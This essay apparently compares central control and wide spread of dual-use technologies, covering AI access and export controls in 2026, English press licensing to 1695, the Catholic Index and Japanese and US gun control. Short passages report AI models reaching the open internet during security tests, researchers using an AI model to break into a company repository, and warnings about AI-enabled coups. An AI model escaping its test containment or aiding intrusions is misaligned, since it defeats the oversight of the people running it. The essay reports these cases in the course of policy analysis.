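# Central control and wide distribution of dangerous technologies, from printing to AI

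## What is at stake in holding a capability centrally or spreading it

Some technologies help almost everyone but can also do great harm. Explosives open mines and bring down buildings. Companies that make DNA to order supply vaccine researchers, but could by mistake supply someone who wants to build a pathogen. Such technologies are usually called *dual-use*, and any society that has one must decide who gets it. It can keep the technology in a few hands, let everyone have it, or choose something in between. States have faced this choice over printing presses, guns, nuclear reactors and ciphers, and in 2026 they face it over the most capable AI models.

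On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, its main American rival in AI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Publishing the details would have shown banks and hospitals which systems to replace, but it would also have shown thieves which ones to attack. The companies instead told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They do not seem to expect the weaknesses to stay secret for ever. They noted that American laboratories are not the only ones in the field, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. In the meantime both companies are hurrying to move their own systems to newer standards without these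 weaknesses, a change they had planned for several years from now and have brought forward to the first half of 2027.

*Concentration* means keeping a capability with one or a few holders, such as a state, a guild or a company. *Diffusion* is the spread of a capability to many holders, whether by policy or despite it. A *middle position* gives some people part of a capability, on conditions. A middle position needs a *gatekeeper*, the body that decides who gets access, which may or may not be part of the state.

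The two companies chose concentration for now, to use the rest of the *adaptation buffer*. This is the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, in which people can build defences. A buffer makes most sense for a *fixed capability*, a set level of ability such as finding one class of flaw. What the best system can do changes over time, and a few holders may keep the most advanced abilities to themselves long after any fixed capability has spread.

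### Making, owning, using and deciding

Discussions of concentration often conflate making a tool, owning it, using it and deciding who may use it. These roles are easy to tell apart in the case of a hunting rifle. A factory makes the rifle, a hunter owns and fires it, and the police may have to approve the sale. With AI, one company commonly makes the model, owns it and sets the terms of use, while a vast number of people use it. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's audience at 1.2 billion people a week.

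So one person can call AI highly concentrated, another can call it widely spread, and both can be right. The essay *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* makes this point with a slightly different division: developing models, providing the services that run them, and controlling what the models do from day to day. It described development as becoming concentrated among a few actors while control remained spread among many users.

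One reader objected that the three form a chain, since whoever makes or hosts the models can cut everyone else off and users have only as much control as the owner allows. The author replied that this is like renting servers from Amazon, which has the final say over its machines but makes its money from renting them and in practice leaves customers alone. Contracts or law, the author added, could bind the host of an AI model much as they bind a bank that holds a customer's money. The author conceded that a government could always pass a law to take control from the companies.

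Something close to that happened in June 2026, when the US government directed Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its *frontier models* (models among the most capable in existence at a given time). The government acted under its powers of *export control*, the body of law that requires a licence before goods, software or knowledge may go to foreigners. Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Anthropic's interest in its revenue did not protect its customers' access. The objector was right that users can lose control very quickly. But the government decided this although it had neither made nor owned the models, which is a good reason to count the power to decide separately from ownership.

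Ownership of a capability can also spread while its use stays concentrated. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, or weights, of an *open-weight model*, but running it on a large scale still takes a great many expensive chips. The forum post *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* raises the worry that broad access to weights may do little to spread power if only a few companies and governments can afford to run models in quantity.

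### What can go wrong on each side

When many people hold a capability, the obvious danger is misuse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives very rough figures for how many people one person could harm with the tools of the day: five with a rock, a hundred with a bomb a few centuries ago, and 250,000 with a nuclear weapon in 1945. If a great many people hold a tool as destructive as a nuclear weapon, only one of them has to misuse it to cause harm on that scale.

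When many people hold a capability, the one who uses it harmfully need not mean any harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want the common good, where any member can take some step alone. Each member estimates the step's value, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Whether the step is taken therefore depends on the most optimistic estimate, however sensible the average one is. Suppose the step would really do one unit of harm, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. Each member then has about a 16% chance of mistaking the step for a good one, and in a group of four, the chance that somebody goes ahead is already about half. The paper's real examples include Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits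 to Australia in 1859 for a touch of home and some hunting, something plenty of other people could have done but had not.

Central control limits how many people can use a technology, so far more depends on those who can, and they may abuse their position. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a company that develops advanced AI for internal use could acquire cyberweapons and intelligence tools on the scale of a state's, without a democratic state's checks and balances. The paper also warns that a small group with such systems could attempt a coup that used to require many conspirators. Secrecy makes abuse easier to hide. In *We've Been Here Before*, Aidinoff and Kaiser describe how the American system for classifying nuclear information became a means of silencing critics after the Second World War, because the critics' lawyers often could not see the information they needed.

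A holder may also shape in its own favor the rules meant to restrain it, which political scientists call *capture*. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a country or company with a temporary lead could use its influence over national and international regulation to make the lead permanent.

Central control also carries a risk of theft, because thieves know where to go when something valuable is kept in one place. In September 2026, Deutscher (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* that researchers had used a rival company's model to break into one of the leading AI companies. A successful thief gets the capability without passing any gatekeeper, so the second holder may be exactly the one the monopolist most wanted to exclude.

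Finally, a single holder is a single point of failure. When Anthropic's models became unavailable in June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the government that it was dangerous to take away the best defensive tools without a good reason, according to the Associated Press. Accidents also happen when only a few organizations hold a capability. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and identified four security tests, all built by the same outside partner, in which its models had reached the open internet, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

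Adding more gatekeepers does not simply solve these problems. Bostrom and colleagues point out that their result also applies in reverse: when any one of several parties can block a step, the most pessimistic estimate decides, and too many good steps fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) holds that neither concentration nor diffusion is automatically safe, and that the outcome depends on factors such as accountability and whether anyone can contest a decision. That is surely true, but it leaves open how to compare the two.

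### The arithmetic of many holders and of one

Some simple probability helps with the comparison. Suppose that N people hold a tool, that each misuses it in a given year with probability p, and that they act independently of one another. One holder gets through the year without misuse with probability 1 − p. All N do so with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one misuse in the year is what remains:

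1 − (1 − p)^N

In the table, p is 1 in 100,000. This and the other figures in the calculation are made up, and serve only to show how the formula behaves.

| Holders | Chance of misuse in one year | Chance in one year if defenders stop 80% of attempts | Chance over 20 years with those defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 2% | 33% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 18% | 98% |
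| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 86% | over 99.9% |

With ten thousand fairly trustworthy people, the chance of misuse is 9.5% each year, and with a million, misuse is nearly certain. The table includes a column on defenders because spreading a capability can also help the people who guard against it, by letting them study it and build with it. If they stop four attempts in five, 9.5% falls to about 2%. The risk therefore depends heavily on the *offence-defence balance*, which is whether spreading a capability helps attackers more than it helps defenders. Defence becomes harder as the number of people grows. To hold a million people to the same 2% a year, defenders would have to stop 99.8% of attempts.

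Suppose a single holder has a 2% chance each year of abusing the tool or letting it leak. The chance of this happening at least once in 20 years is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. Ten thousand holders with good defenders against them carry the same risk, so on these numbers a monopoly is no safer. If the single holder were ten times as reliable, at 0.2% a year, the 20-year risk would drop to about 4%, and monopoly would look much safer. An appendix to *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives a conversion for such comparisons, in which a holder who is k times as dangerous as the reference person counts as k people. The monopolist at 2% a year is therefore equivalent to about 2,000 ordinary holders at 1 in 100,000 a year.

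*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) applied the same model to technologies that could end civilisation, multiplying the exponent by the number of years. The median time until the first use is then roughly 0.7 divided by N times p, which is seven years for 10,000 holders without the extra defence. The paper estimated N roughly from the 180,000 or so author names that appeared on five or more scientific papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. Sotos had no such count for p, which combines malice, folly, mental illness and ineptitude. Most disagreements about diffusion are probably about the value of p, which nobody has measured.

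The model also assumes that holders act independently, which is false if they copy one another's crimes or all rely on the same faulty product. An average hides the person who acquires the tool in order to misuse it. That person's p is 1, and as Sotos notes, one such holder makes misuse certain however the others behave. The formula also counts misuses without accounting for their severity. Misuse by one of ten thousand holders might result in a burglary or an epidemic, and abuse by a monopolist might result in a leaked file or a dictatorship that lasts for decades. Someone who fears the dictatorship most can consistently accept a higher yearly risk from diffusion.

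### Kinds of middle position

A middle position tries to alter the terms of this sum. It can cut the number of holders, screen out the dangerous ones, weaken the tool or improve the odds of stopping an attempt. The historical cases supply at least six kinds:

- Licensed makers: only approved workshops may produce the tool, as with printing presses in England until 1695.
- Graded permits, which get harder to obtain as the item gets more dangerous. Australian gun law works this way.
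- Inspected peaceful use. A country may run nuclear reactors if it lets inspectors check that no material goes into bombs.
- A weakened public version, such as the degraded satellite positioning signal that the United States once gave civilians. In 2026 Anthropic did something similar when it released Fable, a limited version of its stronger model Mythos.
- Checks on ingredients, for cases where the recipe is already public. Sellers watch who buys certain chemicals or orders certain stretches of DNA. This depends on a *choke point*, a scarce input or a narrow stage of supply at which someone can control access.
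- *Vetted access*, which goes only to users whose identity and purpose the gatekeeper has checked.

Ways of spreading a capability differ in how easily they can be reversed. A gatekeeper can revoke a permit or close an online account, but it cannot recall a published recipe or a set of model weights that thousands of people have copied. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* proposes that restrictions on AI should be stricter the harder a release is to reverse, with different thresholds for online access to a model, commercial deployment and the release of weights.

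### How far historical cases can guide the choice

History offers only a poor sample for judging which of these arrangements hold up. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. The main stated reason for choosing these four was that influential people were already proposing to borrow from them. Vermeer also wanted cases that differed from one another, which helps. Still, technologies become famous through a bomb or a scandal, and a control that worked quietly for a century is easier to overlook because it leaves less to write about.

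Retellings of famous cases can also leave out important events. In 1975 a group of scientists, almost all of them life scientists, met at Asilomar in California and recommended safety rules for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. People still cite the meeting as proof that scientists can govern risky research by themselves, but that version omits about half of the events. Aidinoff and Kaiser describe what came next. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, a board that included ordinary citizens held public meetings twice a week through the autumn of 1976, under threat of a complete ban on the research. The city then passed an ordinance stricter than the federal guidelines. Several other American cities also held debates.

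The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* collects 55 analogies for AI and traces how they affect which risks reach the regulatory agenda and which policies look natural. The comparison to nuclear weapons is among the most influential. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. These works commonly cite similarities in the scale of possible harm and the dual-use character of both technologies. They also list serious differences: AI is software and hard to monitor, it changes fast, private companies lead its development whereas states led the early nuclear programmes, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger.

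Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison is still useful despite these differences, because much of its value does not depend on likeness. It provides a developed vocabulary for deterrence and arms races, and it makes radical proposals easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered handing atomic energy to an international body. It also provides warnings, including that a policy which worked for uranium will fail for software. These are fair reasons to study nuclear history but weak reasons to copy nuclear institutions. The review's sample also leans towards people who find the comparison useful, since Hatz included only works that engage with a nuclear case and draw recommendations from it. Nuclear history was also more complicated than short accounts suggest. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* describes President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian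 nuclear technology as an attempt to limit the spread of weapons, make nuclear development respectable and shape the post-war order, all at the same time.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that historical comparison can reveal patterns, even though no two technological changes are fully parallel. Vermeer found that, across very different technologies, ideas, designs and code were much harder to govern than physical objects, and the controls that worked tended to focus on objects. AI involves both, since the chips that run a model are objects and its weights are a file. Printing did too, and officials could search for a press far more easily than they could recall what it had printed.

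## Printing: licensed presses and their end in England in 1695

For almost 140 years England tried to control what people read by controlling who could print. Presses were a good point of control because they were heavy and needed trained workers and a stock of metal type. Printing with movable type had spread across Europe from about 1450, and it was dual-use because the same workshop could print both Latin grammars and calls to rebellion.

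### How the licensing system worked

In 1557 Queen Mary and her husband Philip gave a charter to the Stationers' Company, the guild of London's printers, booksellers and bookbinders. From then on only its members, and a few people with special royal permission, could print in England. The company's officers could search workshops and seize illegal books. The company kept a register, and a member who entered a title in it gained the sole right to print that title.

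The Crown gave the guild a profitable monopoly, and in exchange the guild policed the press without pay.

The Star Chamber, a court of royal councillors and judges that sat without a jury, tightened the system by decree in 1637. Every book now needed an official's licence before printing, and London could have only twenty master printers. Parliament abolished the court in 1641, as civil war approached, but restored licensing two years later with its own ordinance. The poet John Milton attacked the ordinance in *Areopagitica*, which is still the best-known English argument against licensing.

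When the monarchy returned in 1660, everything Parliament had enacted without a king's consent became void. Charles II could punish people for publishing a bad book, but he had no general system for stopping one before it appeared. His secretary of state told the House of Commons that the "exorbitant Liberty of the Press" had helped cause the rebellion. Parliament responded with the Licensing Act of 1662. *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (Deazley, 2008) describes the Act as largely the decree of 1637 with Parliament's authority behind it.

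Under the Act, a licenser had to approve the text of each new book, with different licensers for different subjects. A lawful printer then printed it, put his name on it and had to identify the author if the licenser asked. No new master printers could set up until deaths had reduced their number to twenty. Entry in the company's register protected the owner's exclusive right, and the king's library, Oxford and Cambridge each received a copy. Royal messengers and the company's officers could search for anything printed in breach of these rules.

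The searches could be very broad. Robertson (2020), in *Habermas and the English Public Sphere Reconsidered*, cites a warrant from early 1662 that named no author, printer or title and let its holders enter any house, shop or warehouse to look for seditious or unlicensed works. Under the Act, searchers needed a special warrant to enter the houses of peers. The Act would expire after two years unless Parliament renewed it.

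### Why the guild was a poor policeman

Roger L'Estrange, who ran the licensing system for most of its existence, did not trust the guild he had to work with. In 1663 he published a tract arguing that printers and booksellers, who were supposed to support regulation, were the ones undermining it. The tract won him the post of Surveyor of the Press, which he held until 1688, and he quarrelled with the guild throughout.

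L'Estrange had a point, because a bookseller had good reason to hunt down pirated copies of a title he owned but much less reason to hunt down a seditious pamphlet that was selling well. The Act addressed the problem by giving royal messengers some of the searching, which earlier decrees had left entirely to the company. But it also confirmed the company's privileges, so the company kept the profits from them while doing less of the searching.

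Others in the trade also presented their interests as matters of security. In 1660 a group of printers who resented the booksellers' control of the company asked the king for a separate guild, arguing that only this could prevent seditious printing. The king did not grant it.

Licensing may have encouraged the publications it was meant to stop. George Ridpath, who was writing to protect his own newspaper, argued in 1696 that the wait for a licence destroyed the market for news. He thought booksellers made up the loss with work that no licenser would pass and that paid better. Another critic estimated that licensing cost each printer or bookseller £20 to £40 a year, which buyers ultimately paid.

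Printing surged after the Act lapsed in 1679, during a political crisis over whether Charles II's Catholic brother James should inherit the throne. Parliament did not revive the Act until 1685. In 1680 Charles tried to regain some control with a proclamation against unlicensed newsbooks. Some writers still feared punishment. Gilbert Rule, a Presbyterian, left his name off a book he wrote in 1680 to answer an Anglican opponent, but he signed his next reply, in 1689.

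### Locke's memorandum and the vote of 1695

By the 1690s, after a revolution had replaced James with William III and Mary II, the Act had powerful opponents. When Parliament renewed it in 1693, eleven lords protested that it left all learning at the mercy of a "mercenary, and perhaps ignorant Licenser".

In 1694 the philosopher John Locke wrote a memorandum against the Act for his friend Edward Clarke, a member of the Commons. Much of it concerned the price and quality of books. The Stationers held exclusive rights to classical Latin authors, and Locke complained that their editions were badly printed and far too expensive, while the Dutch, whose trade was free, sold books for much less. He thought it absurd for anyone to own the works of writers who had died before printing existed. For living authors, he suggested a right that ended after perhaps 50 or 70 years.

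Locke also objected to licensing itself. He wanted people to be free to print whatever they were free to say, and to answer for it in court if it broke the law. He argued that gagging a man because he might talk sedition was no more justified than locking up everyone who might commit a crime. The Act's terms were also so vague that those in power could block any book they disliked.

On 11 February 1695 the Commons dropped the Act from a list of laws to renew, without counting votes. The House of Lords put it back. In April Clarke took the Lords a statement of the Commons' reasons for refusing to renew it. The Lords gave way the next day, and the Act expired on 3 May.

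Historians still disagree about what the Commons meant by this. The Victorian historian Thomas Macaulay held that the Commons said "not a word" on whether unlicensed printing was good or bad for society. Deazley largely agrees, and points out that most of the Commons' reasons concerned restraint of trade, the company's abuses and its control over the classics. On this reading, the press became free because MPs were tired of a monopoly.

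Robertson argues that principle mattered too. One of the Commons' reasons was that the Act banned "offensive" books without defining the word, so books against Catholicism would count as offensive if James were still king. Another was that broad search warrants invaded liberty and property. Clarke and a friend also told Locke in March that supporters of the old system preferred to talk about property, a popular word, "which Licensor is not".

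Macaulay's version is too strong, since an objection to letting the government of the day decide what is offensive is surely an objection of principle. But the vote also looks less like a clear choice for a free press because, on the day the Commons rejected the old Act, they asked a committee under Clarke to draft a new one. Deazley's *Commentary on Locke's Second Treatise on Government (1690)* (2008) shows that the new bill would still have required licences for books on religion, law, history and affairs of state. It died in committee, mainly because it did not protect the booksellers' property and they lobbied against it, although their guild had long upheld licensing.

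The evidence that Parliament acted on principle is much stronger for the years that followed. Over the next decade it considered at least twelve proposals to regulate the press, counting Clarke's, and passed only one, a narrow law against blasphemy. After a bill failed in 1699, one member explained that the Commons thought it contrary to the liberty of a free people for any one person to judge what was fit to publish.

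Party politics also helped. When parties expect to alternate in power, each has reason to fear a licenser appointed by the other. In 1704, Daniel Defoe imagined a licenser who rejects a book unread because he knows the writer to be "a damn'd Whig, or a rank Jacobite" (a member of one of the two main parties, or a supporter of the exiled James). Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Defoe's Essay on the Regulation of the Press 1704*, adds that politicians had by then found an uncensored press useful for their own propaganda.

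Robertson's counts from a catalogue of early English printed works give an idea of what changed:

| Year or period | Titles published in a year |
|---|---|
| 1670 | 1,434 |
| 1687 | 1,457 |
| 1691–94 (average) | 1,749 |
| 1715 | 3,001 |
| 1719 | 2,176 |

The rise began before licensing lapsed, probably because the revolution had given people more to argue about. The year 1715 was also exceptional, with an election and an armed rising in favour of James's son. Even so, the total for 1719, a quieter year, was about 24% above the 1691–94 average. The catalogue also understates the growth, because it counts a newspaper as one title however many issues appear. These figures are good evidence that the end of licensing mattered, but they don't show why the Commons ended it.

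### Answering for a book after publication

After licensing ended, the state no longer approved books in advance, but it could still punish the people responsible for them. In May 1695 the Lords Justices, who governed while the king was abroad, declared that it was still a crime to publish seditious libel, meaning material that brought the government into contempt.

Penalties for publishing work only if the state can find someone to punish. Locke had proposed that every book carry the name of its printer or bookseller, who would answer for it as if he had written it unless he could produce the person he got it from. Defoe wanted the last seller to count as the author of any book without a name on it. Either rule would have given everyone who printed or sold a book a reason to know where it came from. Clarke's bill contained a similar scheme, but the bill failed.

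A writer in 1699 pointed out that laws punishing people after publication take effect only when "the Infection is propagated to a considerable Degree", whereas a licenser can stop a book before it reaches readers. This is still the main argument for prior approval, and it is strongest where a single publication could do great and permanent harm. A single pamphlet seldom could, since another could answer it and a prosecution could deter later ones.

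Enforcement was patchy. The government's lawyers advised in 1695 that officials could no longer search houses for presses under a general warrant, and needed specific information given on oath. Newspapers multiplied faster than Robert Stephens, the official messenger of the press, could track them. But the government could punish printers severely when it chose to. It executed John Matthews, a nineteen-year-old printer's apprentice, under a treason statute of 1708 for producing a pamphlet in support of the exiled Stuarts, and nobody in England has been put to death for printing since.

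Parliament also taxed the press. The Stamp Act of 1712 put a duty on newspapers and short pamphlets, which drove a number of them out of business. Publishers then found a loophole, which Parliament did not fully close until 1725. The tax made political news more expensive without anyone having to read and judge it first.

The booksellers had spent years trying to regain ownership of their titles by telling Parliament that they faced ruin, without success. From 1706 they borrowed an argument from Defoe and said that piracy discouraged learned people from writing. The copyright act of 1710 gave authors, or whoever bought their rights, the sole right to print a new book for 14 years, which a living author could extend by another 14. Booksellers could now own titles without helping the state censor books, as the old bargain had required.

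Licensing was a long-lasting middle position, surviving in some form from 1557 to 1695, with breaks in the early 1640s and from 1679 to 1685. It worked well as a monopoly for its holders but much less well as a filter on what was printed. The Commons' first complaint in 1695 was that the Act had "in no wise answered the end for which it was made". The arrangement that followed, in which anyone could print but had to answer for the result, has proved more durable. It survived at least a dozen proposals to change it in its first ten years, when it was most vulnerable.

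### What stricter control cost: the Catholic Index

The Catholic Church went further than England. From the 1540s, Catholic universities, cities and inquisitions issued indexes of forbidden books and authors. The first Roman Index, of 1559, condemned about a thousand writings. More than half contained nothing against religion and were condemned because their authors had left the Catholic faith. Anyone who read or kept a forbidden book risked excommunication and the loss of their property.

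Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021), in *Freedom of the Press?*, tested whether the lists worked. They matched 2,118 condemned authors to a catalogue of about 710,000 editions printed in Europe up to 1650. For each list, they looked at cities within 500 kilometres of where it was issued, in the three decades before and after, and compared the change in printing for listed and unlisted authors. A general slump in the book trade would affect both groups, so it would not distort the result.

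Before the Paris Index of 1544, an author it would later list had a 2.3% chance of appearing in print in a given city in a given decade. Afterwards that chance fell by 1.5 percentage points relative to other authors, or about two thirds. The Venice Index of 1549 had a similar effect. In Spain almost nothing changed, probably because the Inquisition had been prosecuting authors and printers there since 1478, leaving little to suppress. Before most of the indexes appeared, the chances of being printed had followed similar trends for listed and other authors, which makes it more likely that the lists caused the drop.

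The lists worked best where their issuers had power. The Venice Index cut the chance of printing by 3.0 percentage points inside the Venetian state and by 1.2 points outside it. Older histories describe Parisian business moving to Lyon and Holland. According to The New York Review of Books, librarians in Protestant Oxford used the Index as a guide to Protestant scholarship worth collecting. A restriction in one country can send trade to its neighbours and advertise the forbidden goods.

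Becker and colleagues also report that cities that printed more forbidden authors attracted more famous people and grew faster. It is harder to conclude that the printing caused this, because a city that tolerated such books may have been attractive for other reasons.

### Missing books and deterred authors

A ban can reduce knowledge by removing existing books, so that later scholars cannot build on them, and by steering people towards safer subjects. Michelangelo Ricci, a capable Roman mathematician of the seventeenth century, gave up mathematics and became an authority on church law, and lists of banned books do not show what he might otherwise have written.

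Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) tried to measure both effects in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*. They collected data on nearly 3,000 published scholars from Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, and counted each one's publications in modern library catalogues. The median fell from 93 for scholars of 1470–1539 to 27 for those of 1680–1749. In the early periods, censored authors were far more widely published than the rest. That gap later narrowed, as one would expect if the most talented people had moved to safer topics.

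Their model has two kinds of book, compliant and revolutionary. Each generation reads what the last one left, keeps the best ideas of each kind and adds to them. Printers then choose whichever kind of book promises more. The Church removes a fraction β of the revolutionary books. If R is the number of revolutionary authors for every compliant one, the model comes down to a simple rule:

R in the next generation = (1 − β) × R²

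R is squared because when revolutionary books are common, readers find better ones and then write better ones themselves. Without censorship, revolutionary authors therefore take over if they start above 50% of the total and die out if they start below it. Blasutto and de la Croix estimate the censorship rate, β, at 18%, which raises the tipping point to about 55%. The estimated share in 1470–1539 was 52%, between the two thresholds, so even this fairly modest rate could turn slow growth into decline. By the last period the share had fallen to 29%, compared with 62% in a simulation without censorship.

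To separate the two effects, they changed one thing at a time. They measured output by the logarithm of publications per scholar, which averaged 1.82 lower with censorship than without. The average fell by 1.24 when only the books got worse, and by 1.50 when only the mix of authors changed. These add up to more than 1.82 because the losses overlap. For example, a mathematician who has already switched to church law loses nothing more when mathematics books get worse. After they divided the overlap in proportion, each effect accounted for roughly half of the fall.

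Without censorship, the average log of publications would have been 43% higher, with a range of 27% to 59% under other assumptions. That is a gap of 1.82 in natural logarithms, which means about six times as many publications for a typical scholar, rather than 43% more. Undoing Italy's economic decline would have raised the log figure by only 12%.

An effect this large depends heavily on the model's tipping point, which nobody can observe directly. The test of the model on Britain also sets censorship to zero, although England licensed books until 1695. British scholars had their highest median output, 210 publications, in 1610–79, when licensing was in force most of the time. English licensing was probably much less harmful to scholarship than the Index, or else the model overstates the effect of censorship in Italy.

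### The Ottoman ban that may not have happened

The Ottoman Empire is the usual example of a total ban on printing. Many histories say that Sultan Bayezid II forbade it in the 1480s on pain of death and that Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. If they are right, this would be the clearest case of a state holding back a technology for centuries and losing learning as a result.

The historian Kathryn Schwartz challenged the story that Ottoman sultans banned printing in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017). Nobody has produced the text of either supposed decree, and the claim comes from European writers, the earliest of whom wrote about a century after the supposed first ban. Jewish printers were also working in Istanbul by the early sixteenth century, which rules out a complete ban on the technology. A narrower ban on printing in Arabic script is still possible, and in 1727 Ibrahim Müteferrika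 obtained the sultan's permission before he opened a press for books in Turkish. But a printer might seek permission for protection or prestige, and readers who were well served by scribes may have had little interest in printed books. The Ottoman case is too uncertain to be evidence of what a society loses by banning a technology.

### Harm from printing itself

Wider printing also spread ideas that got people killed. Heinrich Kramer's *Malleus Maleficarum*, a manual for finding and prosecuting witches, was first printed in the 1480s. In *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe*, Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao (2024) studied 553 cities between 1400 and 1679. They found that trials became more common after new editions of the manual came out, and that cities also copied neighbours that had already held trials. Historians usually put the number of people executed for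 witchcraft in Europe at 40,000 to 50,000. Courts, religious conflict and local fears also contributed to these deaths.

A licenser would probably not have stopped the *Malleus*. Becker and colleagues note that Pope Innocent VIII issued the first general papal rules on printing in 1487. Three years earlier he had issued a bull supporting Kramer's pursuit of witches, and Kramer printed it at the front of the book.

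## Firearms: disarmament in Japan and graded permits in the United States and Australia

Rulers who wanted to control guns, like those who wanted to control printing, often began with the workshops. Japan is the standard example, but the usual claim that it controlled them so well that it gave up guns altogether is mostly wrong. Its actual history is more useful for understanding how a middle position between central control and wide distribution can last.

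### Perrin's story of a country that gave up the gun

Noel Perrin, who taught English at Dartmouth College, told the story in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), which Watt (1979) summarised in a review, *A Giant Step Back*. Portuguese sailors brought two matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, in the middle of a long civil war, and Japanese smiths were soon making excellent copies. By 1575 one army could put 10,000 gunners into a battle. About twenty years later the Japanese landed 40,000 in Korea.

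The Japanese then began to abandon the gun from 1603, when the Tokugawa shoguns came to power. These military rulers kept the country at peace after the civil wars. Perrin thought the main reason was resentment among the samurai, the hereditary warriors. They had spent their lives mastering the sword, and a quickly trained peasant with a matchlock could now kill them. The government monopolized gun-making and allowed very little of it. Guns returned only after 1853, when an American naval squadron under Commodore Perry arrived and Japan's rulers saw that they could not defend the country with medieval weapons.

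Perrin took this as proof that people can control technology, and rejected the view that they will inevitably do anything they learn to do, such as altering DNA. Watt was not convinced, because a feudal country that had closed itself to foreigners and was enjoying a long peace seemed to him a poor test.

People arguing about gun control drew on the book for many years. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun*, found that supporters of strict laws cited Japan as the most successful programme in history, while the gun-rights advocate David Kopel cited it as something only a dictatorship could have done. Japanese historians have pointed out since the 1980s that the guns had not disappeared, although both sides assumed they had.

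### The guns that stayed in the villages

In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who was then unifying Japan, ordered peasants to hand over their weapons. The first article of his order listed guns, but the second mentioned only swords, and his officials mostly collected blades. In Kaga province they took 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords and 160 spears, and recorded no guns. Enomoto explains that the order was meant chiefly to show who was a warrior, since wearing two swords was the sign of one.

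Under the Tokugawa, peasants often had more guns than the warriors who governed them. In Matsumoto, a territory ruled by a regional lord, peasants held over 1,000 guns in 1687 and the lord's warriors held 200. On Shiiba mountain in the south, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. A common estimate for the whole country is 150,000 to 200,000 guns, but it is based on the number of samurai, so the true figure could be far higher.

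The historian David Howell argued in 2009 that for most of this period the Japanese regarded village guns as farm tools. Officials recognised three uses: scaring animals away from crops, hunting and, rarely, self-defence. One survey in Matsumoto counted 1,040 guns, with 439 listed for scaring animals, 87 for hunting and 14 for self-defence. Officials confiscated the other 500.

A peasant's gun nominally belonged to his lord, whose officials kept the register, but the village ran the system from day to day. Enomoto describes a man who asked to keep his gun for another year. The other villagers judged him selfish and gave it to someone they trusted. Villagers also sealed guns that nobody was using and reported repairs to keep the register accurate.

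The villagers had an advantage over any modern licensing office in judging an applicant, because they had known him all his life. They also had a strong reason to be careful, since an order of 1610 set death as the penalty for everyone in any village that used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water.

Lords and peasants also seem to have had an unspoken agreement. Peasants who rose up to demand lower dues fired guns as signals but not at people, and lords did not fire on them. The great exception was the Amakusa uprising of 1637–38, in which both sides shot to kill. Even after that, the area's new lord gave the confiscated guns back to the peasants in 1639.

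### What is left of Perrin's argument

The shoguns controlled the making of guns and kept guns out of war. From 1607 they tried to confine manufacture to the town of Nagahama, where smiths needed approval from the capital for what they made. The smiths received a stipend whether or not they made any guns, which removed a reason to sell in secret. At Sakai, another gun-making centre, output fell from 3,883 guns in 1653 to at most about 500 a year around 1700.

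Controlling the workshop did not fully control the supply of guns, though. Getting permission to buy or replace a gun was slow, so villagers turned to local smiths and unregistered guns. In the early nineteenth century officials searched for these "hidden guns" and offered to register them without punishing the owners. Most turned out to be ordinary farm guns.

Peace probably did more than the rules. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) describes how Japan went from permanent war to a centralised and peaceful state, in which guns became a domesticated and common part of life. Japan had no serious civil war for more than two centuries after 1638, and nobody nearby had both the means and the need to start an arms race. The shoguns had also restricted foreign trade, so a discontented lord could not easily buy better weapons abroad.

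This arrangement caused Japan's firearms technology to stagnate. The Japanese knew of the flintlock, a more advanced gun, from 1643, but never adopted it widely. That did little harm until rivals with modern weapons arrived by sea. By then the arrangement had lasted about 250 years, a very good record for a middle position, but it depended on keeping competitors out.

Enomoto traces modern Japan's strict gun laws to 1945 rather than to the samurai. The Allied occupation made a reluctant Japanese government collect weapons from civilians, eventually by inspecting each household.

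### The American tax that inflation wore away

Since 1934, the United States has graded weapons by how dangerous they seem rather than trying to disarm its villages. The National Firearms Act, passed that year in response to gang violence, required owners to register certain weapons and put a $200 tax on making or transferring one. According to the Federal Register (2026), the Act now covers machine guns, silencers, rifles with barrels under 16 inches, shotguns with barrels under 18 inches, and "destructive devices" such as grenades. Another category, "any other weapons", includes guns disguised as pens or umbrellas. The Act does not cover ordinary rifles and shotguns.

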